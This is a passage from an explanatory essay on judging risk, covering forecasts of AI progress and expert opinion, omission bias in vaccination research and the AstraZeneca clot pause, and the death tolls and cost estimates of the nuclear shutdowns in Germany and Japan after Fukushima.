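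Forecasts that extend the trend can also be too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model stood at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by year-end. Cotra allowed for faster growth and chose 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. Within weeks, a new model measured about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. Flattening can't explain this error, because Cotra had steepened the trend. The growth rate had risen, which is hard to predict from past data.

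Forecasts of the more distant future have moved the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, describes two surveys of AI experts taken a year apart. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. On the expert panel, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI is likely to be by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

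A forecaster who uses all the available information should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If the revisions keep going in one direction, the first one should have been larger. Two surveys are too few to establish such a pattern, and one big surprise could account for both changes. But the benchmark record from 2021 to 2026 suggests that many forecasters have revised too little after each surprise.

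### Short-term accuracy and the risk of extinction

The experts in the 2022 tournament were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, and specialists were also more worried about the long-run danger from AI. These results don't show that the worried participants were right, because the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

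This result could mean that foresight about the next three years is unrelated to foresight about the next 80, or that 38 questions measured foresight poorly. If only a tenth of the variation in people's scores reflected skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and a belief would appear as about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from chance. The test could easily have missed a moderate link, though probably not a strong one.

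The argument from AI progress to extinction also depends on more than AI's abilities. A person may correctly predict that an AI will win an Olympiad gold medal and be wrong about whether people can control such a system. Underestimating AI's abilities therefore does not show that someone underestimates its dangers, although anyone who was confident because they expected slow progress should reconsider. Nobody can score an extinction forecast the way Little scored the political scientists' forecasts, because there is only one outcome, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened.

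More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would be a much bigger surprise for the superforecasters, but it would still be weak evidence about extinction.

### Why experts are more positive than the public

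The expert panel also asked what AI would do to the United States over the next 20 years.

| Opinion | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The figures in the first row are not evidence of negativity bias in the public or of wishful thinking among experts, some of whom work for AI companies. The 20 years have not passed, so nobody can compare the answers with what happened. Respondents also gave an overall verdict, which combines a forecast with a value judgement. Two people who predict the same benefits and harms can therefore reach opposite verdicts if one is more loss averse.

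They may also have different people in mind. An AI scientist and a translator could agree on how many jobs will disappear and how much cheaper medicine will become, and still reasonably disagree about whether the overall effect is good, because the translator's job is among those at risk. The superforecasters' record does not settle the matter either, because they were the most positive group but had also been the least accurate on AI progress in 2022.

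Two findings count against the view that the public is simply more pessimistic than experts. The public was no more negative than experts about relationships, and it expected slower AI progress. Its median date for an AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. So the public's greater worry does not come from expecting more powerful AI. It may come from expecting more harm from weaker AI, from giving the same harm more weight, or from distrusting the companies that build it.

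To find out which, researchers would have to ask each group for the probability of particular effects, such as a rise in unemployment or a fall in the number of close friends people report, and separately ask how good or bad each effect would be. They could then compare the probabilities with what happened and treat the value judgments as a matter for debate.

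## Vaccination: harm from acting and harm from not acting

Researchers can tell more easily whether people overestimate a harm or overweight it when they study vaccines than when they study AI. They can state the risks of accepting and of refusing a vaccine in the same unit, deaths per 10,000 children, and see whether people refuse the vaccine even when it is the safer option. If people understand the figures and still refuse, a false belief about the risks cannot be the reason.

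### A vaccine that kills fewer children than the flu

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, described a flu that kills 10 of every 10,000 children under three. A vaccine prevents the flu completely but sometimes has fatal side effects. Twenty people marked every vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old, and every rate at which they would support a law requiring vaccination.

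Anyone who only wanted fewer deaths would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 children in 10,000. The average limit was about 5.5 for a person's own child and 5.75 for the law. Someone with either limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 7 children in 10,000, although it would save three more than it killed. Ritov and Baron also varied the story without changing the number of deaths.

| Version of the story | Highest vaccine death rate accepted, own child (per 10,000) | Highest rate accepted, law |
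|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only 100 in 10,000 children are susceptible to the side effects, and no test can identify them | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with the explanation that a chemical in the body makes them susceptible | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails, so some vaccinated children die of flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

People tolerated more deaths when the vaccine failed to prevent them than when it caused them. They also tolerated fewer deaths when they learned that some children were at special risk, although nobody could find out which children. Ritov and Baron think people hesitate to vaccinate because they want the missing information first. Waiting is sensible when it will provide that information, but in this case it could not.

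If deaths from the vaccine are losses and the flu deaths it prevents are gains, accepting at most 5.5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths implies a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 1.8, close to the typical estimate for monetary gains and losses. But some people accepted no vaccine risk at all, and Baron and Ritov point out that loss aversion could explain this only if those people gave the lives saved no weight. Reluctance to vaccinate also fell sharply when subjects learned that the children who would die from the vaccine were the same ones the flu would have killed.

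How many people were reluctant is less clear. Ritov and Baron wrote in 1990 that most subjects across their studies showed no bias, though a substantial minority could still harm a vaccination programme. In 1994 they wrote that most people in one of the experiments had answered well below 9. People were less reluctant when they simply chose between treatment and no treatment. Spranca and colleagues found that when a treatment carried a 15% risk of death and the disease 20%, people refused the treatment in 13% of cases because they did not want to be responsible for deaths.

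### Whether the questions created the reluctance

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the earlier studies gave no convincing evidence of a general omission bias. They objected, among other things, that the results depended on the response scale and that balancing one probability against another is complicated. They said researchers should simply ask people whether they would vaccinate.

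The 1990 paper contains some support for this objection. In a further experiment, Ritov and Baron reversed the question and asked 40 people how deadly a flu would have to be before they would use a vaccine with a given death rate. For a vaccine that killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584 in 100,000, or 258 times the vaccine's death rate. For one that killed 1,000 in 100,000, it was about 11 times the vaccine's rate. The first method had implied a ratio of less than 2. A few very large answers may have raised the later averages, but a stable preference should not vary this much with the wording. The first scale also stopped at 10, so people who misunderstood the task or ticked boxes carelessly could only look too reluctant to vaccinate.

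Connolly and Reb also found that the wish to avoid regret pushed some people away from vaccination and others towards it. *Making sense of perceptions of risk of diseases and vaccinations* reports a similar pattern in interviews with parents. Most parents, whether or not they had vaccinated their children, identified more with the statement that they would feel worse if a child died of an illness they could have prevented.

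Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004) with new data, collected using improved methods, that still showed omission bias. They now attributed most of it to a distinction between causing harm directly and indirectly. They accepted that people differ a great deal and that some prefer action, but argued that the bias justifies concern even if only a substantial minority show it.

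The psychologist Gilad Feldman and his colleagues have since tested omission bias more widely. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) describes their repeat of the tennis story with 313 people. Each person read only one ending, which answered the common criticism that the difference comes from comparing an act with an omission side by side. Subjects still judged the harmful act more immoral than the harmful omission, by about 0.45 standard deviations. However, they expected more regret after inaction than after action, which counts against regret as the cause.

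Feldman's group then pooled 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*. The average effect was again 0.45 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.77, though some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results. Omission bias still looks real, but it was stronger for moral blame than for decisions.

Some studies link omission bias to real vaccination decisions. Baron and Ritov cite a survey by Asch and colleagues, in which parents who resisted the whooping cough vaccine were more likely to show the bias. Those parents also held different beliefs about the vaccine, so the bias may not have caused their refusal. According to *Nudging Immunity*, DiBonaventura and Chapman found that adults who rejected a hypothetical vaccine that was safer than the disease were also less likely to take a free flu vaccination. One possible reason, from *When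 taking action means accepting responsibility*, is that parents with a stronger omission bias expected to feel more to blame for side effects.

### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In March 2021 European governments faced a choice like the one in the experiments, except that nobody knew the vaccine's risk. By 10 March, doctors had reported 30 cases of blood clots among about 5 million people in the European Economic Area who had received the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 EU countries that had suspended the vaccine by 16 March, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Denmark and Sweden. The United Kingdom, which had given it to about 11 million people, kept using it.

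On 18 March, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, announced its preliminary finding in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). It concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks and that clots in general were no more common than usual. But it also found a possible link between the vaccine and a rare combination of clots and low blood platelets. Among people under 50, doctors had reported 12 clots in the veins that drain the brain, compared with 1.35 expected from pre-pandemic rates. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, though the agency warned that the normal rate was hard to estimate. It had reviewed 25 cases of the rare clots among about 20 million recipients, and nine of the patients had died.

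Most countries resumed vaccination within about a week. By 23 April the agency put the risk of the unusual clots at about 1 in 100,000, so the regulators who paused were responding to a real danger rather than one they had imagined out of fear. Denmark and Norway never resumed using the vaccine. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) studied 28 countries, 12 of which restricted the vaccine to older people from April. The UK's vaccine committee advised offering an alternative to people under 30.

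### The two risks by age

Age mattered because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people, while the clots seemed more common in younger ones. *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, which studies how to explain risks, compared the clots with the intensive care (ICU) admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks. It used three levels of exposure to the virus: low (2 infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the British level in March 2021), medium (6) and high (20).

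| Age | Clots caused per 100,000 vaccinated | ICU admissions prevented, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure | Break-even wait for another vaccine, low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 22 weeks |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 | 5 weeks |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 | 10 days |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 | 4 days |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 | under 2 days |

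The last column is calculated from the others. At low exposure, 100,000 unvaccinated people in their twenties would have 0.05 extra ICU admissions a week (0.8 ÷ 16). If a clot is as bad as an ICU admission, they could wait up to 22 weeks for an equally effective vaccine that does not cause clots before the extra ICU admissions outweighed the 1.1 clots avoided. For people in their sixties, waiting more than two days would do more harm than good. At high exposure, the limit for people in their twenties falls to about two and a half weeks.

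Based on these figures, the age limits look like a sensible response to the risks, at least where other vaccines were available. A writer in UnHerd (2021) who had called the pause "stupid and harmful" conceded that the balance for people under 30 was close. As the Winton Centre points out, the comparison leaves out some benefits. The vaccine also prevented less severe illness and reduced spread to other people, and its protection could last longer than 16 weeks, while the clot risk came only once.

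An omission bias of the size in Ritov and Baron's experiment would have changed few of these decisions. Someone who counted each clot double would still have accepted the vaccine at any age over 30, in all three scenarios. With the same weighting, people in their twenties at medium exposure would have been indifferent, because both sides came to 2.2. Among people in their sixties, only those who refused any vaccine risk or misjudged the figures would have turned it down.

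The balance also depends on the infection rate. By 30 April the British rate had fallen to about 0.6 per 10,000 people a day. At that rate, and on the April estimates of clot risk, people in their thirties would break even too, with 0.8 ICU admissions prevented and 0.8 clots caused per 100,000 people vaccinated. *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm* (2021), an Australian government document, used a low-exposure scenario of 29 infections per 100,000 people in 16 weeks, about 1/77 of the number in the Winton Centre's. If nothing else differed, the vaccine would then prevent about 0.2 ICU admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties, no more than the number of clots it caused. Declining it in such a place could be reasonable, provided there was time to get vaccinated before an outbreak.

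### Whether the pause was a mistake

Regulators did not have these figures when they paused the vaccine. The argument for waiting before an irreversible decision applied, because an injection cannot be undone and they expected better evidence within days. Spain's health minister said the country was acting "in the interest of caution", and precaution is also a principle of European law. The pause allowed time to discover a risk that changed the advice for younger people.

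The argument is much weaker for older people. Even if the vaccine had caused all 30 clots reported by 10 March, that would have been 0.6 per 100,000 recipients, compared with 14.1 ICU admissions prevented per 100,000 people in their sixties at low exposure. Late or missing reports could have hidden more clots, but the true number would have had to be more than 20 times higher to exceed the number of ICU admissions prevented. Each week of delay led to about 0.9 more ICU admissions per 100,000 people of that age at low exposure, and about 8 more at high exposure. Regulators could have let vaccination of older people continue while they investigated, although they then had little evidence about which age groups were at risk.

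Critics worried more about trust than about the lost week. On the day of the agency's statement, The BMJ's *Restoring confidence after the covid-19 Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine pause* (2021) called restoring confidence an uphill battle and cited Ritov and Baron's experiments. In a YouGov poll of about 8,000 people in seven countries from 12 to 18 March, more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy considered the vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier surveys. Bloomberg's *Vaccine Hesitancy Rose in EU After Pause in AstraZeneca Shots* (2021) reports a wider rise in hesitancy in another survey. But news of the clots might have reduced trust even without a pause.

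Jain and Lorgelly compared 19 countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine with 9 that did not, from the third to the eighteenth week of 2021, to see whether uptake grew more slowly in the first group after the pause. They adjusted for vaccine supply and for lasting differences between countries. In the countries that paused, the share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted, and the share with two doses was 1.49 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The share with a first dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine was 0.56 points higher than predicted, also within the range of chance.

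This does not rule out harm. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about six points either way for first doses, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. People in the nine other countries also heard about the pauses, which would make the two groups more alike. Jain and Lorgelly left out Denmark and Norway because those countries never restarted, so the results don't show the effect of a permanent withdrawal.

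Surveys taken during the episode also suggest that the damage was limited. Comerford, Olivarius and colleagues were already asking British adults about their vaccination plans when the suspensions became headline news on 15 March (*Did Negative News Regarding the Oxford AstraZeneca Vaccine end in Vaccine Hesitancy?*). Comerford titled a summary of the results *AstraZeneca suspension increased concern but did not change vaccination intentions in UK*. Economists who compared survey answers from before and after the EMA's statement found that the vaccine's return substantially restored people's intention to get vaccinated. In May 2021, the New Statesman's *Is vaccine hesitancy hindering the global roll-out?* reported no sign outside the United States that the scares had seriously affected uptake.

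Regulators can argue that people trust a system that visibly stops to check. Jain and Lorgelly suggest that the short pause and the reassurance that followed limited the damage, and they advise regulators not to abandon their usual safety procedures only because they worry about public confidence. Their results are compatible with that view, but uptake did not clearly rise in the countries that paused, so it remains unproven that caution protects trust.

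### Remedies for reluctance

The Winton Centre drew its charts with the two risks side by side so that readers could compare them quickly. The European Medicines Agency used the same design in its *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021), which compared clots with hospital admissions, ICU admissions and deaths. The Winton Centre published its charts without reporting a trial of them. In May it revised them to name other possible benefits and harms, as its *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) explains.

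Such charts should help people who misjudge the risks, but may do less for people who know the risks and give side effects more weight. Ritov and Baron's subjects saw both death rates and were still reluctant to vaccinate. The charts might reduce that reluctance a little by presenting ICU admissions and clots as comparable harms, since reluctance fell when people learned that the vaccine and the flu would kill the same children. A trial could test this by showing one group only the clot risk, a second both risks as text, and a third the chart, then recording who gets vaccinated.

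Studies have had mixed results on whether the bias changes when people decide for somebody else. Ritov and Baron found no reliable difference between decisions about a person's own child and decisions about a law. Spranca and colleagues found the bias equally strong whether subjects imagined being a patient, a doctor or a public health official. But earlier work by Ritov and colleagues found that people in positions of responsibility can lean towards action, and the meta-analysis by Feldman's group found tentative signs that both responsibility and perspective affect the bias.

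Ritov and Baron also argue from what people would choose if they didn't know who would be harmed. If a person must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population, each member of that population is twice as likely to die if the person does nothing, so each would want the person to act. Ritov and Baron reject the reply that the decider would regret acting more, because the decider's feelings should not count for more than other people's lives. The argument is persuasive for a law that covers all children, but less so for someone who thinks killing is wrong in itself. That person may refuse to kill even when every possible victim would want them to.

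Health campaigners also try to make people see inaction as a choice. *Omission bias*, from the Canadian campaign ScienceUpFirst, warns that choosing not to vaccinate can feel safer without removing the risk. The message suits parents who expect to feel guilty only about side effects, but knowing about the bias may not be enough, because Baron and Ritov observe that it occurs even in people who are aware of it. *Nudging Immunity* instead proposes making vaccination at school or day care the default, so that parents would have to act to refuse it.

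## Nuclear power after Fukushima

The reactor shutdowns after the Fukushima accident lasted much longer than the pauses in AstraZeneca vaccinations, which most European regulators ended within about a week. Japan kept nearly all its reactors off for more than four years, and Germany closed its reactors for good. Fossil fuels replaced much of the power, and economists estimate that this switch killed more people than the accident's radiation is likely to. That makes both decisions look like overreactions to a frightening event, though some of the arguments against nuclear power are not based on fear.

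### Two ways of stopping

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. At the time, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated a plan to close them by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the newest into the 2030s. After some 250,000 Germans protested, the government took eight older reactors offline and soon returned to the 2022 date. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russian gas was short.

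Japan passed no phase-out law. Its power companies had to stop each reactor for regular inspections, and after the accident they could not get permission to start them again. By May 2012 none was running. Two then ran for about a year, and no other reactor restarted until August 2015.

Status-quo bias alone cannot explain Germany's decision to close working reactors, because closing them was a change, though many Germans may have thought of the older phase-out plan as the status quo. In Japan, the reactors stayed off unless an official took responsibility for restarting them, so omission bias could have prolonged the shutdown.

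### Coal smoke in Germany

In a 2020 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the effects of the closures up to 2017, by which time Germany had shut ten reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on data about power plants, electricity demand, weather and fuel prices to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. The closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 TWh more and gas plants 8.3 TWh more, and net imports rose by 10.2 TWh.

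Jarvis and colleagues then calculated the emissions from the extra fuel, using the rates each plant had reported, and the deaths from those emissions, using earlier estimates of the damage from large coal plants. They estimated more than 1,100 extra deaths a year.

| Yearly cost of the closures | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution, at $7.9 million each | 8.7 |
| Climate damage from 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $50 a tonne | 1.8 |
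| Dearer fuel and imports | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Savings on accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 12.2 |

A second method of estimating the death toll, which related pollution readings near the plants to the plants' output, gave a cost of $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths a year, but counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, notes that the figure of 1,100 deaths also leaves out deaths in neighbouring countries.

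The working paper's total of $12.2 billion a year depends heavily on the value placed on a life. At $3 million per death, it falls to $6.4 billion. If the closures also caused Germany to build more wind and solar power, as it planned to, the total is $10.4 billion. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, the version published in a journal in 2022, estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The top of that range is about a quarter below the working paper's total, which was worth about €11 billion. In both versions, most of the cost comes from air pollution.

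*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates 24,000 premature deaths, or 1,600 a year over the 15 years to March 2026. The figure is closer to the working paper's than it looks, because Germany closed seven more reactors after 2017.

### How likely an accident would have to be

Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year, closing the reactors about ten years early would cost about $250 billion between 2011 and 2032. The Fukushima accident cost $750 billion by high estimates, so the closures would break even if they removed a one in three chance of an accident on that scale. With the lower published cost estimates for the closures, the break-even chance is roughly 10% to 25%.

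The real chance of such an accident in Germany was almost certainly much lower than the break-even chance. Spencer Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as big as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance of having one over 21 years was between about 0.4% and 1%. A person with a λ of 2 would count the accident's harm double, which halves the break-even chance to 5% at the lowest, still several times the estimated chance.

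This rough calculation assumes that the closures would cost as much in 2031 as in 2012, although wind and solar power were replacing coal. An accident in a densely populated part of Germany might also cost more than Fukushima did. But even at the lowest published cost of the closures, a 1% chance of an accident would justify them only if the accident cost about $7 trillion, roughly twice Germany's annual GDP.

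### Cold homes in Japan

Japan's share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years, and household electricity prices rose with it. By December 2014, electricity in the Tokyo region cost 38% more than in January 2011. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines how the higher prices affected people in 21 large cities. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. Regions' dependence on nuclear power had ranged from zero to 44%, and their prices rose at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of prices from national trends.

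They found that a 10% rise in the price of electricity cut household consumption by about 3%. Deaths rose in cold weather, and rose more when electricity was more expensive, mainly from heart and circulatory disease. Price had an effect only below 0°C. They attributed 320 of the roughly 1,680 cold-related deaths a year in the 21 cities to higher prices, or 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was as cold and reacted the same way, the national total was over 4,500.

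| Cause of death | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Radiation from the accident, projected | 130 |
| Evacuation, up to March 2015 | 1,232 |
| Cold and dearer electricity in 21 cities, 2011–2014 | 1,280 |
| The same for all of Japan | over 4,500 |

The radiation figure comes from John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson, whose estimates ranged from 15 to 1,100 deaths. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has since said it does not expect a detectable rise in cancer among residents. The evacuation did far more harm, and many of its victims were frail people whom rescuers moved hastily from hospitals and care homes. These deaths count toward the accident's toll, but they also show how harmful a response to radiation can be.

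In an earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The estimated 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together, so this conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country.

The death estimate also assumes that the shutdown caused the whole price rise. Oil was expensive in those years, and electricity prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. If prices elsewhere would also have risen by 14% without the shutdown, the shutdown caused between half and two-thirds of the increase in Tokyo, Kansai and Hokkaido. The national figure would then be about 2,300 to 2,900 deaths, still more than the accident's toll. Neidell and colleagues did not count deaths from the extra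 air pollution, which would raise the figure.

### Dread

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied why some technologies frighten people more than others. They asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also rated nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people take it voluntarily, whether it is new, and whether it can kill many at once. The researchers reduced these characteristics to two broad dimensions, which later studies usually called dread and unfamiliarity. Nuclear power was near the extreme on both. The dimensions also helped to predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

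In a follow-up, League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items on the list, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members thought it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They ranked it as riskiest because of the worst year, in which they expected on average about 100 times as many deaths. They disagreed with the experts about how bad a disaster could be and how much weight to give it, rather than about the usual death toll.

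A person may reasonably fear one accident that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one each, because the single accident also destroys a community. But this is not a reason to prefer coal, which may have killed about 1,000 people a year in Germany.

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that averaging over many people makes dread look more important than it is, and that dread explains much less of the difference between individuals. People may also dread a technology because they already think it is dangerous. The surveys do not show which comes first.

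### The affect heuristic

Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested the role of feeling more directly in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing by how it makes them feel. Risky technologies often survive because they are useful, so risk and benefit tend to go together in the world, but people tend to see riskier technologies as less beneficial. This tendency became stronger when students had to hurry, which suggests that people rely on a general impression when they have little time to think.

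In a second experiment, students read a short text describing only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text had not mentioned risk. In 2022 Gilad Feldman's group repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people and found the same pattern, except that people who read that the benefits were low did not rate the risks higher.

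If the result carries over to real news, reports of a meltdown would also make people rate nuclear power's advantages, such as clean air, lower. Nobody has shown that this happened after Fukushima. Dread might also make an accident seem more probable, as severity did in some of Harris's experiments.

### When the odds stop mattering

Jarvis and colleagues' calculation would persuade only people who care whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 33%. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee showed in 2001 that people can be surprisingly indifferent to such differences. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting an electric shock.

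| What the student might suffer | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The payments for the $20 roughly followed the odds, while those for the shock barely changed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect and argued that it leads voters to demand protection from vivid but very unlikely disasters. Strong emotion may not be the only cause. Peter McGraw and colleagues pointed out that people can multiply $20 by 1%, but have no obvious way to multiply a shock by 1%. If this is part of the reason, expressing the harm as a number might help.

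Probability neglect differs from the overweighting of small chances in prospect theory. Overweighting would make a person pay too much to avoid a 1% risk, but still far more to avoid a 99% risk. Someone who neglects probability sees little point in making a reactor ten times safer and will be satisfied only if it closes.

### A principle that forbids everything

Governments often justify such decisions with the precautionary principle. The European Commission's version, from 2000, lets institutions act to protect health before it is fully clear whether a risk is real or how serious it is. Sunstein accepts weak versions like this one, which only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues against a stronger version, which requires action against any possible serious harm.

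Sunstein argued that the strong version of the precautionary principle, applied evenly, forbids every option, including doing nothing. In the worked example, it would forbid both adopting the technology, because of its 2% danger, and accepting the existing 3% danger. After Fukushima, it would have forbidden both running the reactors, because they might melt down, and closing them, because smoke from coal plants kills people. Even a slow closure has risks. *Phasing out a risky technology* examines whether German plants had an "endgame problem", in which a fixed closing date gives operators less reason to maintain good practice.

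In practice, the precautionary principle does seem to guide people. Sunstein argues that this is because they apply it only to the risks they notice. Loss aversion makes them focus on what they might lose to a new danger, and they recall vivid accidents more easily than they think of a ban's wider effects. Many people also trust nature more than technology.

### The reply from irreversible harm

Defenders of the principle answer that it should apply only in special conditions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued for choosing the option with the least bad worst case when three conditions hold: nobody can give reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in an unacceptable outcome. This version does not forbid every option, because it compares their worst cases and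 allows the least bad.

Nuclear power fits these conditions poorly. Decades of operation allow at least a rough estimate of how often reactors fail, and its benefits include saving lives. Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who defend a strict principle against risks that could ruin the whole world, say that ordinary nuclear power is not such a risk because they think its possible damage is local enough to weigh its costs against its benefits.

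In 2011 some members of an ethics commission appointed by Merkel rejected nuclear power however unlikely an accident was, because they thought no limit could be put on the damage from a disaster. Others wanted to compare its risks with those of the alternatives. The commission concluded that both views led to a phase-out, because Germany had safer ways of making electricity. The argument was coherent, but the comparison depended on what would replace the reactors, which in the following years was mainly coal.

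Irreversibility is also a reason not to close reactors, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and a dismantled reactor cannot be restarted. The earlier argument for delaying an irreversible decision until more evidence arrives would have favoured pausing the reactors for safety checks while keeping them in working order. Japan's shutdown was closer to that, although its operators have permanently retired more than 20 of the 54 reactors they had in 2011.

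### Waste, cost and proliferation

Some other arguments for a phase-out, such as the problem of waste, do not depend on the chance of a meltdown. Neither Germany nor Japan has a permanent store for its most radioactive waste. But Germany would have needed one even if it had closed every reactor in 2011, and running the reactors longer would only have made it larger. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates of €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour for the combined cost of waste and accident risk. When they assumed a cost of $30 per megawatt-hour, the benefit of closing the reactors rose only to $2 billion a year.

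Cost is a strong argument against building new reactors but a weak one against keeping existing reactors open. The new reactor at Flamanville in France began producing power in 2024, 12 years late, after its estimated cost had risen from €3.3 billion to €13.2 billion. Keeping Germany's reactors running longer would have required an investment of about €500 million each, or €8.5 billion in total, which is what the closures cost in one to three years, according to published estimates.

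Opponents also fear that civilian nuclear programmes spread the materials and skills for making bombs. This is a serious concern about countries building their first reactors. But Germany already had the skills, and the phase-out law did not close its uranium enrichment plant at Gronau.

### Whether the figures changed anyone's mind

Sunstein has recommended cost-benefit analysis as a remedy for these errors because it makes officials write down harms they would otherwise overlook. Jarvis and colleagues likewise want the public to know more about air pollution. They cite a 2015 survey in which more than 81% of Germans supported the phase-out, after four years of extra coal burning. But the survey doesn't show whether the comparison would persuade people who had never seen it.

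In a 2019 experiment, Ahmed Abdulla and colleagues gave about 1,200 Americans information on the risks of each power source and asked them to design an electricity supply for 2050. They estimated that dread led people to choose 40% less nuclear power than they otherwise would have.

The governments of Japan and South Korea each asked a group of citizens to discuss nuclear power. In 2012, 285 Japanese citizens read balanced material and spent a weekend debating how much nuclear power the country should have by 2030. Support for having none rose from about 33% in the first survey to 47% at the end. In 2017, 471 South Korean citizens considered whether their country should finish two partly built reactors, and support for finishing them rose from 37% to 60%.

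The Korean result was less of a success for nuclear power than it seems, because the discussion mostly helped undecided citizens make up their minds. At the start, 36% were undecided, and 57% of those with an opinion already favoured finishing the reactors. More than half of the citizens also wanted South Korea to use less nuclear power in the long run. Both exercises covered costs, values and trust as well as deaths, so neither tested cost-benefit analysis alone. They still make it hard to claim that better-informed people always become more favourable to nuclear power.

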